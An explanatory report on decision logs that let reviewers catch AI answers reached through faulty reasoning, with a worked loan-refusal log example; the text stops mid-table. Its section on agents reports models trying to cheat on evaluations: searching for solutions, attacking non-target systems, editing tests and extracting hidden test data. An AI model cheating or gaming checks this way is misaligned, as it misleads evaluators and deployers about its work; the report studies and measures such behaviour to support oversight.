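# Logging AI decisions so that users can flag right answers reached through wrong reasoning

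## Why a correct answer does not show that the reasoning was sound

Decision logging means recording each answer or decision an AI system produces so that people can examine it later. Banks, hospitals and employers use AI systems to help make decisions about people. Chatbots answer medical and legal questions, and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, write software and handle customer accounts. Most checks on these systems cover the result, such as whether an answer matched the answer key, a borrower repaid a loan, or a program passed its tests. A log lets people check how the system reached the result. This is most useful when the result is right but the reasoning was wrong, because a correct result gives no one a reason to investigate.

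The *outcome* is the final answer, action or decision, judged apart from how the system reached it. The *process* is the evidence, steps and actions that produced the outcome. A *decision log* is the record of one decision: the input, the context, the system version, the steps, the output and anything a human did in response. For a language model, the log may include a *reasoning trace* (also called the chain of thought), which is the text the model writes on the way to its answer. The trace is imperfect evidence about the process because the written steps may not be what determined the answer. A *flag* is a report by a user or reviewer that a logged decision was unsound.

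### Four combinations

An outcome can be right or wrong and a process sound or unsound, which gives four combinations. People who study human decisions have long used this grid. Mauboussin (2007), writing about investment, reproduces a version by Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker, whose names for the four cells are these:

| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | Deserved success | Bad break |
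| **Unsound process** | Dumb luck | Poetic justice |

A bad break can happen without anyone making a mistake. A lender's model can weigh all the available evidence properly and approve a borrower who then falls ill and defaults. This report is about dumb luck, in which flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer. AI researchers usually say that such a system was *right for the wrong reasons*.

An outcome check cannot distinguish deserved success from dumb luck, because both produce the right outcome. Wrong outcomes can also follow from either a sound or a faulty process, but they tend to bring a complaint or a review, which may reveal the fault. Right outcomes usually bring neither. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, labels dumb luck "dangerous" in its own version of the grid and warns that people who confuse process with luck "reward luck and penalize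 sound decisions".

Developers train AI models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, so a correct answer receives the same reward whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and Lu, 2025) credits this method with rapid progress on competition problems but acknowledges that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning".

### Two errors that cancel

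*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked, "What is 15% of 80?" The model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, writes that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12. The answer is correct, because 80 × 0.15 = 12. Advani points out that the model used the wrong multiplier, 0.2 instead of 0.15. The multiplication is also wrong, because 80 × 0.2 is 16. The first error raises the result by 4 and the second lowers it by 4, so they cancel.

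A user who sees only the answer "12" has nothing to flag, but one who also sees the trace can find the error in seconds. The error is worth reporting because the written method fails on other numbers. For example, multiplying by 0.2 to find 15% of 200 gives 40 instead of 30. Such cases are not unusual if Advani's estimate is roughly right that 50–69% of correct answers from three small models rested on flawed reasoning.

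It is more likely that the 12 never came from the multiplication than that the errors happened to cancel exactly. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested a similar idea on a small model with much harder problems. They made the model give a final answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83% where the model's full solution had jumped to the right result without deriving it, which they call a miracle step, and 63% where the solution had other flaws. They suspect that the model partly remembers answers from its training data. Allowing 64 answers is generous, so the experiment does not prove this, but it does show that the correct answer can be among the model's most likely answers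 before it writes any steps.

Miracle steps are one of six kinds of flaw that Mang and colleagues found in correct solutions, and some kinds are much more serious than others. In their mildest example, the solution arrives at x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. Other solutions divide by x without checking that x is nonzero, which it happens to be. More serious flaws include testing a rule on 1, 2 and 3 and declaring it true for all numbers, or assuming that a triangle is equilateral because that makes the problem easier. In a well-known classroom example, striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly reduces 16/63 to 1/3. "Unsound" therefore covers everything from a slip that could not have changed the answer to bypassing the problem completely, and a flag is more useful if it records the kind of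 flaw.

A *shortcut* is a way to reach the right outcome without doing the intended task, such as looking up the answer or relying on a chance correlation. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in medical exam questions that come with an image. Across 13 configurations of open models, accuracy averaged 63% with the image and 54% without it. Given only the answer options, the models still scored 30%. One giveaway was that the correct option was often longer or more specific than the rest. When the researchers edited 306 such questions to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

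Some questions contain legitimate medical clues in their text, and a model may well use the image when it has one, so the 54% is not a count of shortcuts. The score cannot show whether a model took one. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a small text-only model, trained on questions and answers with the images removed, outscored both the leading image-reading models and human radiologists on a chest radiology benchmark, even though it could not read an X-ray.

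### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical case, which dates from the mid-1990s. A project involving several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One of the methods produced rules that a person could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

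Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pneumonia patients with asthma in the data really did die less often than the others. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the care worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Caruana later told the story to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, and added that, according to the doctors, people with asthma also watch their breathing and reach a doctor sooner.

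So a "low risk" label on an asthma patient agreed with the record, and a test against past cases would count it as correct. The 2015 paper lists the 46 facts its dataset held about each patient, which cover history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not the treatment that followed. Asthma could stand in for intensive care because the two nearly always occurred together. But the label was meant to help decide whom to admit, and if a hospital sent asthma patients home because of it, they would lose the intensive care that had made the label correct.

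Whether the process is unsound depends on what the prediction is for. Asthma is good evidence of a better chance of survival under the hospitals' existing practice, but using it to decide who can safely go home would make patients with asthma seem safer to discharge than they are.

No patient came to harm, because the team could read the rule. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which nobody could read. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have repaired that pattern, but they could not find out which similar ones the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients. It too had learned that asthma lowers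 risk, but in a form that a person could see and correct. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the patients, it also linked asthma to lower risk, as well as chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained those two patterns too.

### When the shortcut stops working

A tool can have a good record even if its reasoning is unsound. Suppose a tool sorts cases into two groups using a single cue that has no bearing on the decision but matched the right group in 95% of past cases. Tested on 1,000 of those cases, it gets 950 right. A second tool weighs the evidence that does bear on the decision and gets 900 right. Anyone choosing on accuracy alone would pick the first tool.

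Then conditions change, and the cue holds in only 60% of new cases. The first tool now gets 600 of 1,000 right, so its errors rise from 50 to 400. The rival still gets 900 right, provided its evidence is as informative about the new cases as it was about the old ones.

Real systems are more likely to mix the two. If a system uses the shortcut in a share *s* of cases, the shortcut holds in a share *h*, and the sound process is right in a share *a*, then

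accuracy = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

With *s* at one half and *a* at 0.9, accuracy is 92.5% on the past cases and 75% on the new ones. The drop cannot be predicted from the past figure. A reviewer who saw in the logs that half of the decisions relied on the cue would have had reason to flag them while they were still right 95% of the time.

A deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, cannot always catch unsound reasoning by watching for a fall in accuracy after launch. That would work in the invented case, though only after a few hundred errors. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer of its dying patients. It keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model bases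 its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, and fast growth means a shorter life, so patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, even though those tumours respond best to it. These patients die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, as the model predicted, and the model now separates long survivors from short ones even better than before. The paper proves that, under quite ordinary assumptions, a model can do this kind of harm without its score falling.

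### The objection that only outcomes matter

Many people will find it fussy to care how a system reached its answers if the answers are right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it still helped their patients. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, put the objection as "a win is a win". On this view, an agent that succeeds by a shortcut nobody foresaw has shown a capability, and evaluators should not dictate its methods.

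They answer that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A test is meant to predict how an agent will behave in use, so a success is meaningful only if the agent would still succeed after a small change to its surroundings or to the software around the model. They mention agents on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, that found the fix in a later version of the same code. Copying a fix won't work on a new bug, because there is no later version to copy from, but an agent that repairs bugs by working out what is wrong has a fair chance of fixing it.

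Kirgis and colleagues are writing about benchmarks, but their argument applies to any deployer that trusts a system with the next case because of its record on earlier ones. It also explains why aspirin is a poor counterexample. Aspirin was tested over decades of use by the kind of people who would go on taking it, and in the same way. The pneumonia models' record came from hospitals that gave asthma patients intensive care, but the models were meant to influence whether those patients were admitted at all.

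The objection does hold where someone can check each answer independently and with little effort. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step, and was too long for any human to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program does the verifying, and that versions of it in several programming languages guard against a bug in any one of them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities had run several independent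 checkers and certified the proof within a day. Any false starts or lucky guesses Claude made do not affect whether the theorem is true.

Few decisions can be checked as completely as a proof in Lean. Lean checks everything a proof asserts, whereas software tests check only part of what people want from a program. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-Bench solutions that pass the tests. Decisions about people are even harder to check. A hospital learns what happened to a patient under the treatment it chose, but not what would have happened under the other one, and a lender does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

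## How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

Published rates range from under 1% to more than 80%. Some of this range is due to real differences between models and tasks, but much of it is because researchers count different things.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and passes the check on 500. It tries a shortcut in 100 runs, and in 20 of those the shortcut gets it past the check. Its cheating rate could be reported as 10% (the share of runs in which it tried a shortcut), 2% (the share of runs in which a shortcut succeeded), or 4% (the share of passes that came from a shortcut). Someone who has received a passing result needs the 4% figure, but even that may understate how often the reasoning was unsound, because some of the other 480 passes may contain errors that happened to cancel out.

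Studies of question answering mostly report what share of correct answers had an unsound process, while studies of agents mostly report how often the agent tried a shortcut.

### Small models and an averaged score

Advani's estimate that 50–69% of correct answers rested on flawed reasoning comes from a study of 10,734 reasoning traces from three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and are small enough to run on a home computer. They answered mathematical word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, science questions from ARC, and HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts. Some prompts asked only for step-by-step reasoning. Others also supplied background text, or told the model to check or criticise its own steps.

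Three other language models then marked every step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A trace's score is the average over its *n* steps:

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average step score was below 0.8. This rule is stricter with short traces than with long ones. In a two-step trace, a single half mark gives 0.75, so a trivial slip is enough to fail it. One wholly wrong step among four also gives 0.75, but one among six gives 0.83, and the trace passes even if the answer depended entirely on that step. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed traces and avoiding false alarms, but acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the argument as a whole.

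The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a sample of 500 steps, their agreement had a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is conventionally considered substantial, but it doesn't show that their judgments were correct, because three language models can make the same mistake.

The 50–69% range covers the three models' averages. Individual results varied more, from 44.3% for Mistral on GSM8K to 83.8% for Qwen on HotpotQA. Qwen had the highest average, and Advani suggests that its longer traces gave it more opportunities to err. That may be right, but when a score is averaged over steps, each additional correct step also reduces the effect of the errors.

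All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The study is good evidence that small models often write bad reasoning before a correct answer, but it gives little idea of how often current chatbots do.

### Mathematics and physics

Stronger models can do just as badly when the graders are strict. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 146 competition problems. The models gave 117 correct answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the solutions in three rounds and found sound reasoning in 58 of them (49.6%). The 117 included 13 answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the graders found none of those solutions sound.

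The graders judged each solution as a written proof, in which every step must follow from the problem and the steps before it. Mang and colleagues reproduce a small model's solution that reaches the correct answer but fails this standard. The problem asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks it for *n* = 1 and, after a faulty argument, declares it the only solution. Most of the difficulty of such a problem is in proving that no other pair works. A user who only needed the pair would have the correct one, but no good reason to believe that there are no others.

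Models with similar final-answer scores can differ greatly in how often their proofs are correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a collection of model-written proofs that people graded. On problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, but only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), which summarises the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only about 8% when graders required a valid proof.

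Mang and colleagues found a similar spread on 32 hard questions. GPT-5 used unsound reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The researchers had picked questions that a small model got right only through unsound reasoning, so the fractions help compare models but don't show the rate on ordinary questions.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) separates fatal gaps from harmless slips, which a strict grader treats alike. A panel of models marked defects in Nemotron 3 Super's solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers. Solutions with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, so at most 17% of these solutions had a fatal defect. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal, so a correct answer is evidence of better reasoning.

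The effect of the definition of wrong reasoning is clearest in physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave 79 very hard questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. The researchers did not count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as false, whereas Guo and colleagues' graders failed solutions for gaps in the logic.

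Yeadon and colleagues then examined how each error affected the solution. In eight of the 24 solutions, the model abandoned the approach that contained the error or corrected the error before reaching its conclusion. Seven had an error in a side claim, and seven had a slip in arithmetic or algebra that left the requested answer unchanged. Only two, or 1.3% of the correct answers, had an error in the argument that supported the answer.

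One of those two questions asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency in a model of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The AI model correctly said that it falls, but its reason was that the amplitude, a different quantity, decreases. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many of a set of values are below 14. The AI model wrongly took two of the values, about 11.79 and 11.85, to be identical, but its count was right because both are below 14.

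Yeadon and colleagues offer the two cases as illustrations and warn against using them to estimate frequency. Their count of 24 is also uncertain. Physicists labelled most of the solutions and two language models labelled all of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The people who settled the labels could also see the correct answer, which may have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss. Correctness itself was less certain than it seems, because 16 of the 99 questions that the team examined closely came with a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. The team had to correct the answers it used.

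### Medicine and law

Medical studies often compare a model's explanation with one that clinicians wrote. *MedGuideX* (2026) reports that GPT-5.0's explanations contained about 51% of the important steps in the clinicians' versions. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on clinical guidelines included about 63%. This comparison does not give an error rate, because a missing step may only mean that the explanation was brief.

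The same researchers also took 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly and asked physicians to compare the explanations without knowing which model had written each. Since the diagnoses were all correct, any difference the physicians saw must have come from the explanations. The researchers concluded that their training had improved the reasoning in ways that accuracy could not show. This comparison does not measure how often correct diagnoses rested on wrong reasoning either.

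There is also evidence that right diagnoses and good explanations usually go together. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), researchers scored the diagnoses and explanations of ten models across 3,033 combinations of case and model. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the cases, and the scores never differed by three points or more. The researchers conclude that this rules out diagnosis by superficial pattern-matching.

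That conclusion goes too far. They asked the models to justify their diagnoses and scored each justification by how well it matched an expert panel's reasoning. A model that reached the right diagnosis by a shortcut might still write the standard justification for it. The correlation does show that very poor justifications seldom accompanied excellent diagnoses.

A model can also give a wrong final answer after writing the right one in its reasoning. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) studied 200 reasoning traces from 40 rare diagnostic cases and report a 68.6% mismatch in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the trace but not in the final answer. A check of only the final answers would record these cases as failures and miss the correct diagnosis in the trace.

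Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for law, where graders may not agree whether the outcome is right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay answering a Thai bar exam question about whom a business could claim against under partnership law. Two human examiners placed the essay in a band for good reasoning with an incorrect final answer. Three language models treated its conclusion as close enough to the official one and placed it in bands for correct answers.

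*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) uses rubrics that break a real court case into issues and the smaller issues they depend on, and graders score each one separately. A grader can then see when a model decided the main issue correctly but missed or misjudged the points that should have settled it.

### When the trace points to a different answer

Researchers can also test whether a trace supports its answer, without checking whether its steps are true. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, did this for about 65,000 traces from six models, which answered multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and government, in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. The researchers translated the traces into English, removed the final answers and asked another model which option the remaining text supported. They counted a trace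 as inconsistent with its answer if the remaining text supported a different option or none in particular.

Among correct answers, the rate was 0.57% to 2.69% for every model in every language except Korean, where it was 6.28% to 8.91%. The rate was much higher among wrong answers, reaching 28% in Korean.

Ovalle and colleagues emphasise a gap between languages written in the Latin alphabet and the rest. For correct answers, nearly all of that gap comes from Korean. Averaged over the six models, the rate is about 1.4% in English and Spanish, 1.3% in Ukrainian, 1.5% in Arabic, 1.9% in Hindi and 7.9% in Korean. Translation may explain part of the Korean figure, since a clumsy translation can obscure which option a trace favoured. For Spanish, the researchers report that a native speaker found errors in 2 of 30 translations.

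The judge, itself one of the six models under study, chose the same option as the human annotators in only 15 of 24 sampled traces (62.5%). With rates as low as 1% or 2%, the judge's mistakes could account for much of the result.

The low rates are compatible with Advani's high ones because Ovalle and colleagues' test passes any trace that leads to the model's answer, even one that relies on false facts. The trace that multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12 would pass because it supports the answer 12.

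### Agents that try to cheat

For agents, the usual measure is cheating, meaning a shortcut that breaks the rules of the task or goes beyond its scope. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where a model has to break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. A language model read the record of each run and labelled any attempt to cheat. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but typical attempts included searching the internet for the solution and attacking a system that was not the target.

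All five models tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these as lower bounds because its automated reviewer may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

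AISI's staff also read the records by hand, and as far as they know, no model succeeded by cheating in the results AISI has published. The rates do not mean that 8–14% of the models' successes were false, because an attempt to cheat can fail, and a reviewer can catch one that works before it counts towards a score.

In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported attempted and successful shortcuts separately. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the hidden string from clues in the question, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Models did succeed by looking up solutions online, but CAISI found only three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models.

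The contrast was similar on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software-bug benchmark. CAISI counted eight instances of o4-mini editing the tests, but the edits didn't affect its score because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. On five tasks, about 1% of the total, o4-mini's code passed the tests but would clearly not have fixed the bug in real use. These false passes must be a larger share of the tasks o4-mini passed, unless it passed all 498.

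Newer models differ even more from one another. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

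These rates come from 25 scenarios. A model's rate in ordinary work depends on how often the work gives it a similar opportunity to cheat. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of them, and each were independent, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

### What cheating does to a capability estimate

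How evaluators treat cheating can change how capable a model appears. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs the model extracted hidden information about a task's tests or its expected answer.

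METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways. When it counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours. When it discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model.

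The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend led METR to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, whereas counting every success, however the model achieved it, would mean accepting the figure of more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its usual rule also has a drawback, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

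### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The main rates differ in what the researchers counted and in what they divided by:

| Source | What counted | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Average step score below 0.8 | Correct answers by small models | 50–69% |
| Guo and colleagues | Reasoning not sound as a proof | Correct answers in competition mathematics | 50% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false step | Correct answers in physics | 16% |
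| Yeadon and colleagues | An error in the argument for the answer | Correct answers in physics | 1.3% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Trace does not support the answer | Correct answers, by model and language | 0.6–8.9% |
| The Decoder, on AISI | Attempt to cheat | All runs | 7.8–14.1% |
| CAISI, on o4-mini | Pass with code that would not fix the bug | All tasks | 1% |

An average of these figures would not describe any system. Converting an attempt rate into a share of right outcomes also requires knowing how often the attempts succeeded and how many runs passed. The agent in the invented example tried a shortcut in 100 runs and passed 500 runs. Those shortcuts could account for anywhere from none to a fifth of its passes, depending on how many worked.

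Wherever researchers in these studies checked the reasoning against the answer, they found some right answers with unsound reasoning behind them, in strong models as well as weak ones. All the rates come from tests with an answer key or rules set in advance, and none covers decisions about loans or job applicants. A deployer that wants a rate for its own system has to sample right outcomes from its own logs, define in writing what counts as unsound reasoning, and have reviewers record whether each flaw they find could have changed the outcome.

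## What a decision log has to record

Reviewers can judge a process only from the parts of it that the log contains. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to assess loan applications, and a loan officer confirms or changes each recommendation. The bank refuses anyone whose debt payments, including the new loan, would exceed 40% of income, and anyone who has defaulted on a debt in the past three years. Anna Keller, an invented applicant, asks for €12,000. The agent recommends refusal and the officer agrees. The log entry reads:

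| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Decision ID and time | L-20417, 9 November 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Application | Anna Keller, born 14 March 1988; €12,000 over 48 months at €310 a month; income €2,600 a month; existing debt payments €900 a month |
| System version | Loan agent 3.2; language model of August 2026; random sampling on |
| Instructions | Prompt version 12: apply the lending policy, using the credit-file search and the affordability calculator |
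| Retrieved document | Lending policy, version 7 |
| Tool call | Credit-file search for "Anna Keller", no date of birth entered |
| **Tool result (exposes the wrong reason)** | **One file: Anna Keller, born 2 September 1961; default in June 2025** |
| Other tool calls | None |
| Reasoning trace | "The credit file shows a default in June 2025. This is within three years, so the policy requires refusal." |
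| Output | Refuse; reason: recent default |
| Shown to the officer | Recommendation and reason; credit file available but not opened |
| Officer's action | Officer 118 confirmed after 9 seconds; no comment |
| Hashes | Previous entry 7be2…; this entry c940… |

The refusal is correct because, with the new loan, Keller's debt payments would be €1,210 a month, or 46.5% of her income. But the agent never did that calculation. It refused her because a different Anna Keller, 26 years older, had defaulted. If the applicant pays off her other debts and applies again, the agent may refuse her for the same false reason, and that refusal would be incorrect.

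### What each level of detail reveals

If the log held only the output, a reviewer would see a loan refused for a recent default, which is an ordinary reason. A large set of outputs can reveal that a system refuses nobody or gives everyone the same reason, but it contains no evidence of how the system reached any of its decisions.

If the log also records the input, the reviewer can calculate the 46.5% and confirm that the refusal was right. Many reviewers would stop there, but a careful one might notice that the application mentions no default. Across thousands of entries, inputs and outputs can also reveal a pattern, such as refusals that correlate with the applicant's postcode. They are much less useful for a single answer, such as the "12" in Advani's percentage example.

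The next level covers the system version, the instructions and the retrieved documents. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was live, which prompt template and settings it used, and who approved them. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. This level exposes an outdated policy that happens to give the same answer as the current one, or a retrieved document that contains the answer. It would not reveal the error in Keller's case, where the version, prompt and policy were all correct.

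A reviewer can see the error in the tool calls and their results, because the dates of birth do not match. The reviewer can also see that the agent never used the affordability calculator. Tool records would also let a reviewer catch a coding agent copying a fix from a later version of the same code. They do not show mistakes that a model makes without using a tool, such as two arithmetic errors that cancel.

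A reasoning trace can expose those, but in Keller's case it makes the decision look better than it was. The trace cites the right policy, and its conclusion follows logically from a false premise, so a reviewer who had the trace but not the tool result would probably approve the decision.

Finally, the log should record what the human reviewer saw and did. Without those fields, Keller's refusal would appear to have passed an independent check. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, that audit logs of critical actions include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. A log could meet that requirement and still leave out what was on the approver's screen. Even a log that includes the screen does not show why the officer agreed. Nine seconds is too short to read a credit file, but an experienced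 officer could have seen in that time that Keller's debts were too high.

### Inputs, execution and outputs

Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log, which may cover thousands of steps, into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent receives before acting: the task and its constraints, the available tools, the stopping rules and any standing instructions to the model. Execution is a loop in which the model writes text, usually ending in a tool call, and receives the result, until it finishes or reaches a limit. The outputs are the final submission and its grade.

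A record of the execution may be enough to show what an agent can do, but a reviewer also needs the full instructions to decide whether it cheated. Searching the web for a solution, for example, is a shortcut if the task rules out outside help but ordinary research otherwise. The instructions can be hard to assemble because they come from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider. Kirgis and colleagues found that these sources sometimes conflict, so a reviewer who sees only one might flag an agent for breaking a rule that another had overridden.

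They also want the log to include what the grader received, its rubric and its decision, because the grade may be wrong. They cite a scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. Anyone looking for right answers with wrong reasoning starts from the answers that a grader passed, so a grading error puts the wrong cases in that group. Keller's refusal had no grader, so the bank would have to record separately how it established that the refusal was right, which here means the 46.5% calculation and the policy version behind it.

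*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share a decision, no single log contains all of it. Suppose one agent had searched for the credit file and passed only the words "recent default" to another, which then refused the loan. The second agent's log would contain no date of birth. A reviewer would also need the first agent's log, and a shared decision ID to match the two.

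### Reconstructing a decision and reproducing it

*Reconstructing* a decision means establishing from the log what the system received, did and returned, while *reproducing* it means running the system again and getting the same result. The Keller entry is detailed enough to reconstruct the refusal, but reproducing it would require the system as it was on 9 November, which may no longer exist.

Even an unchanged system may behave differently on a second run. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each one at random according to the probabilities it calculates. If a trace has 200 tokens and each had a 95% chance of being picked, the chance of getting the same 200 again is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. The second run may well reach the same decision in other words. It may also include Keller's date of birth in the search and so avoid the error.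 Engineers can make a model always pick the most likely token, but when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, small rounding differences between runs can still change which one it picks, and the text may differ from there on.

Providers also retire model versions, and a bank that uses a model over the internet has no copy of its own to run afterwards. The log should at least identify which version made the decision. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for the fields in software monitoring records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance with EU law, counts it as a gap if a log is not linked to the system version in a way that allows reproduction.

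The log also has to keep the result of each database query. If the credit bureau later deletes the old default or improves its search, the query and its time will not be enough to recover the original result. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents questions for providers of hiring systems, developed with a bank's software and compliance teams. They include whether the stored data is enough for full reconstruction, and whether the log covers calls to outside models and the versions used.

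A reviewer can flag the agent's refusal of Keller without reproducing it, because the entry records both dates of birth. Finding out whether the agent would also have refused her with the right credit file requires replaying the decision with that file.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A log is weak evidence if the organisation under review can secretly edit it. Ojewale and colleagues make edits detectable with a hash chain. A *hash* is a short code that a formula calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, and with a good formula any change to the data gives a different one. In the chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

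Their software uses a formula called SHA-256, which is impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy formula. It multiplies the loan amount in thousands of euros by 7, adds 3 times the previous hash, and keeps the last two digits. The chain needs a fixed starting value, here 11.

| Entry | Loan (€ thousand) | Calculation | Hash |
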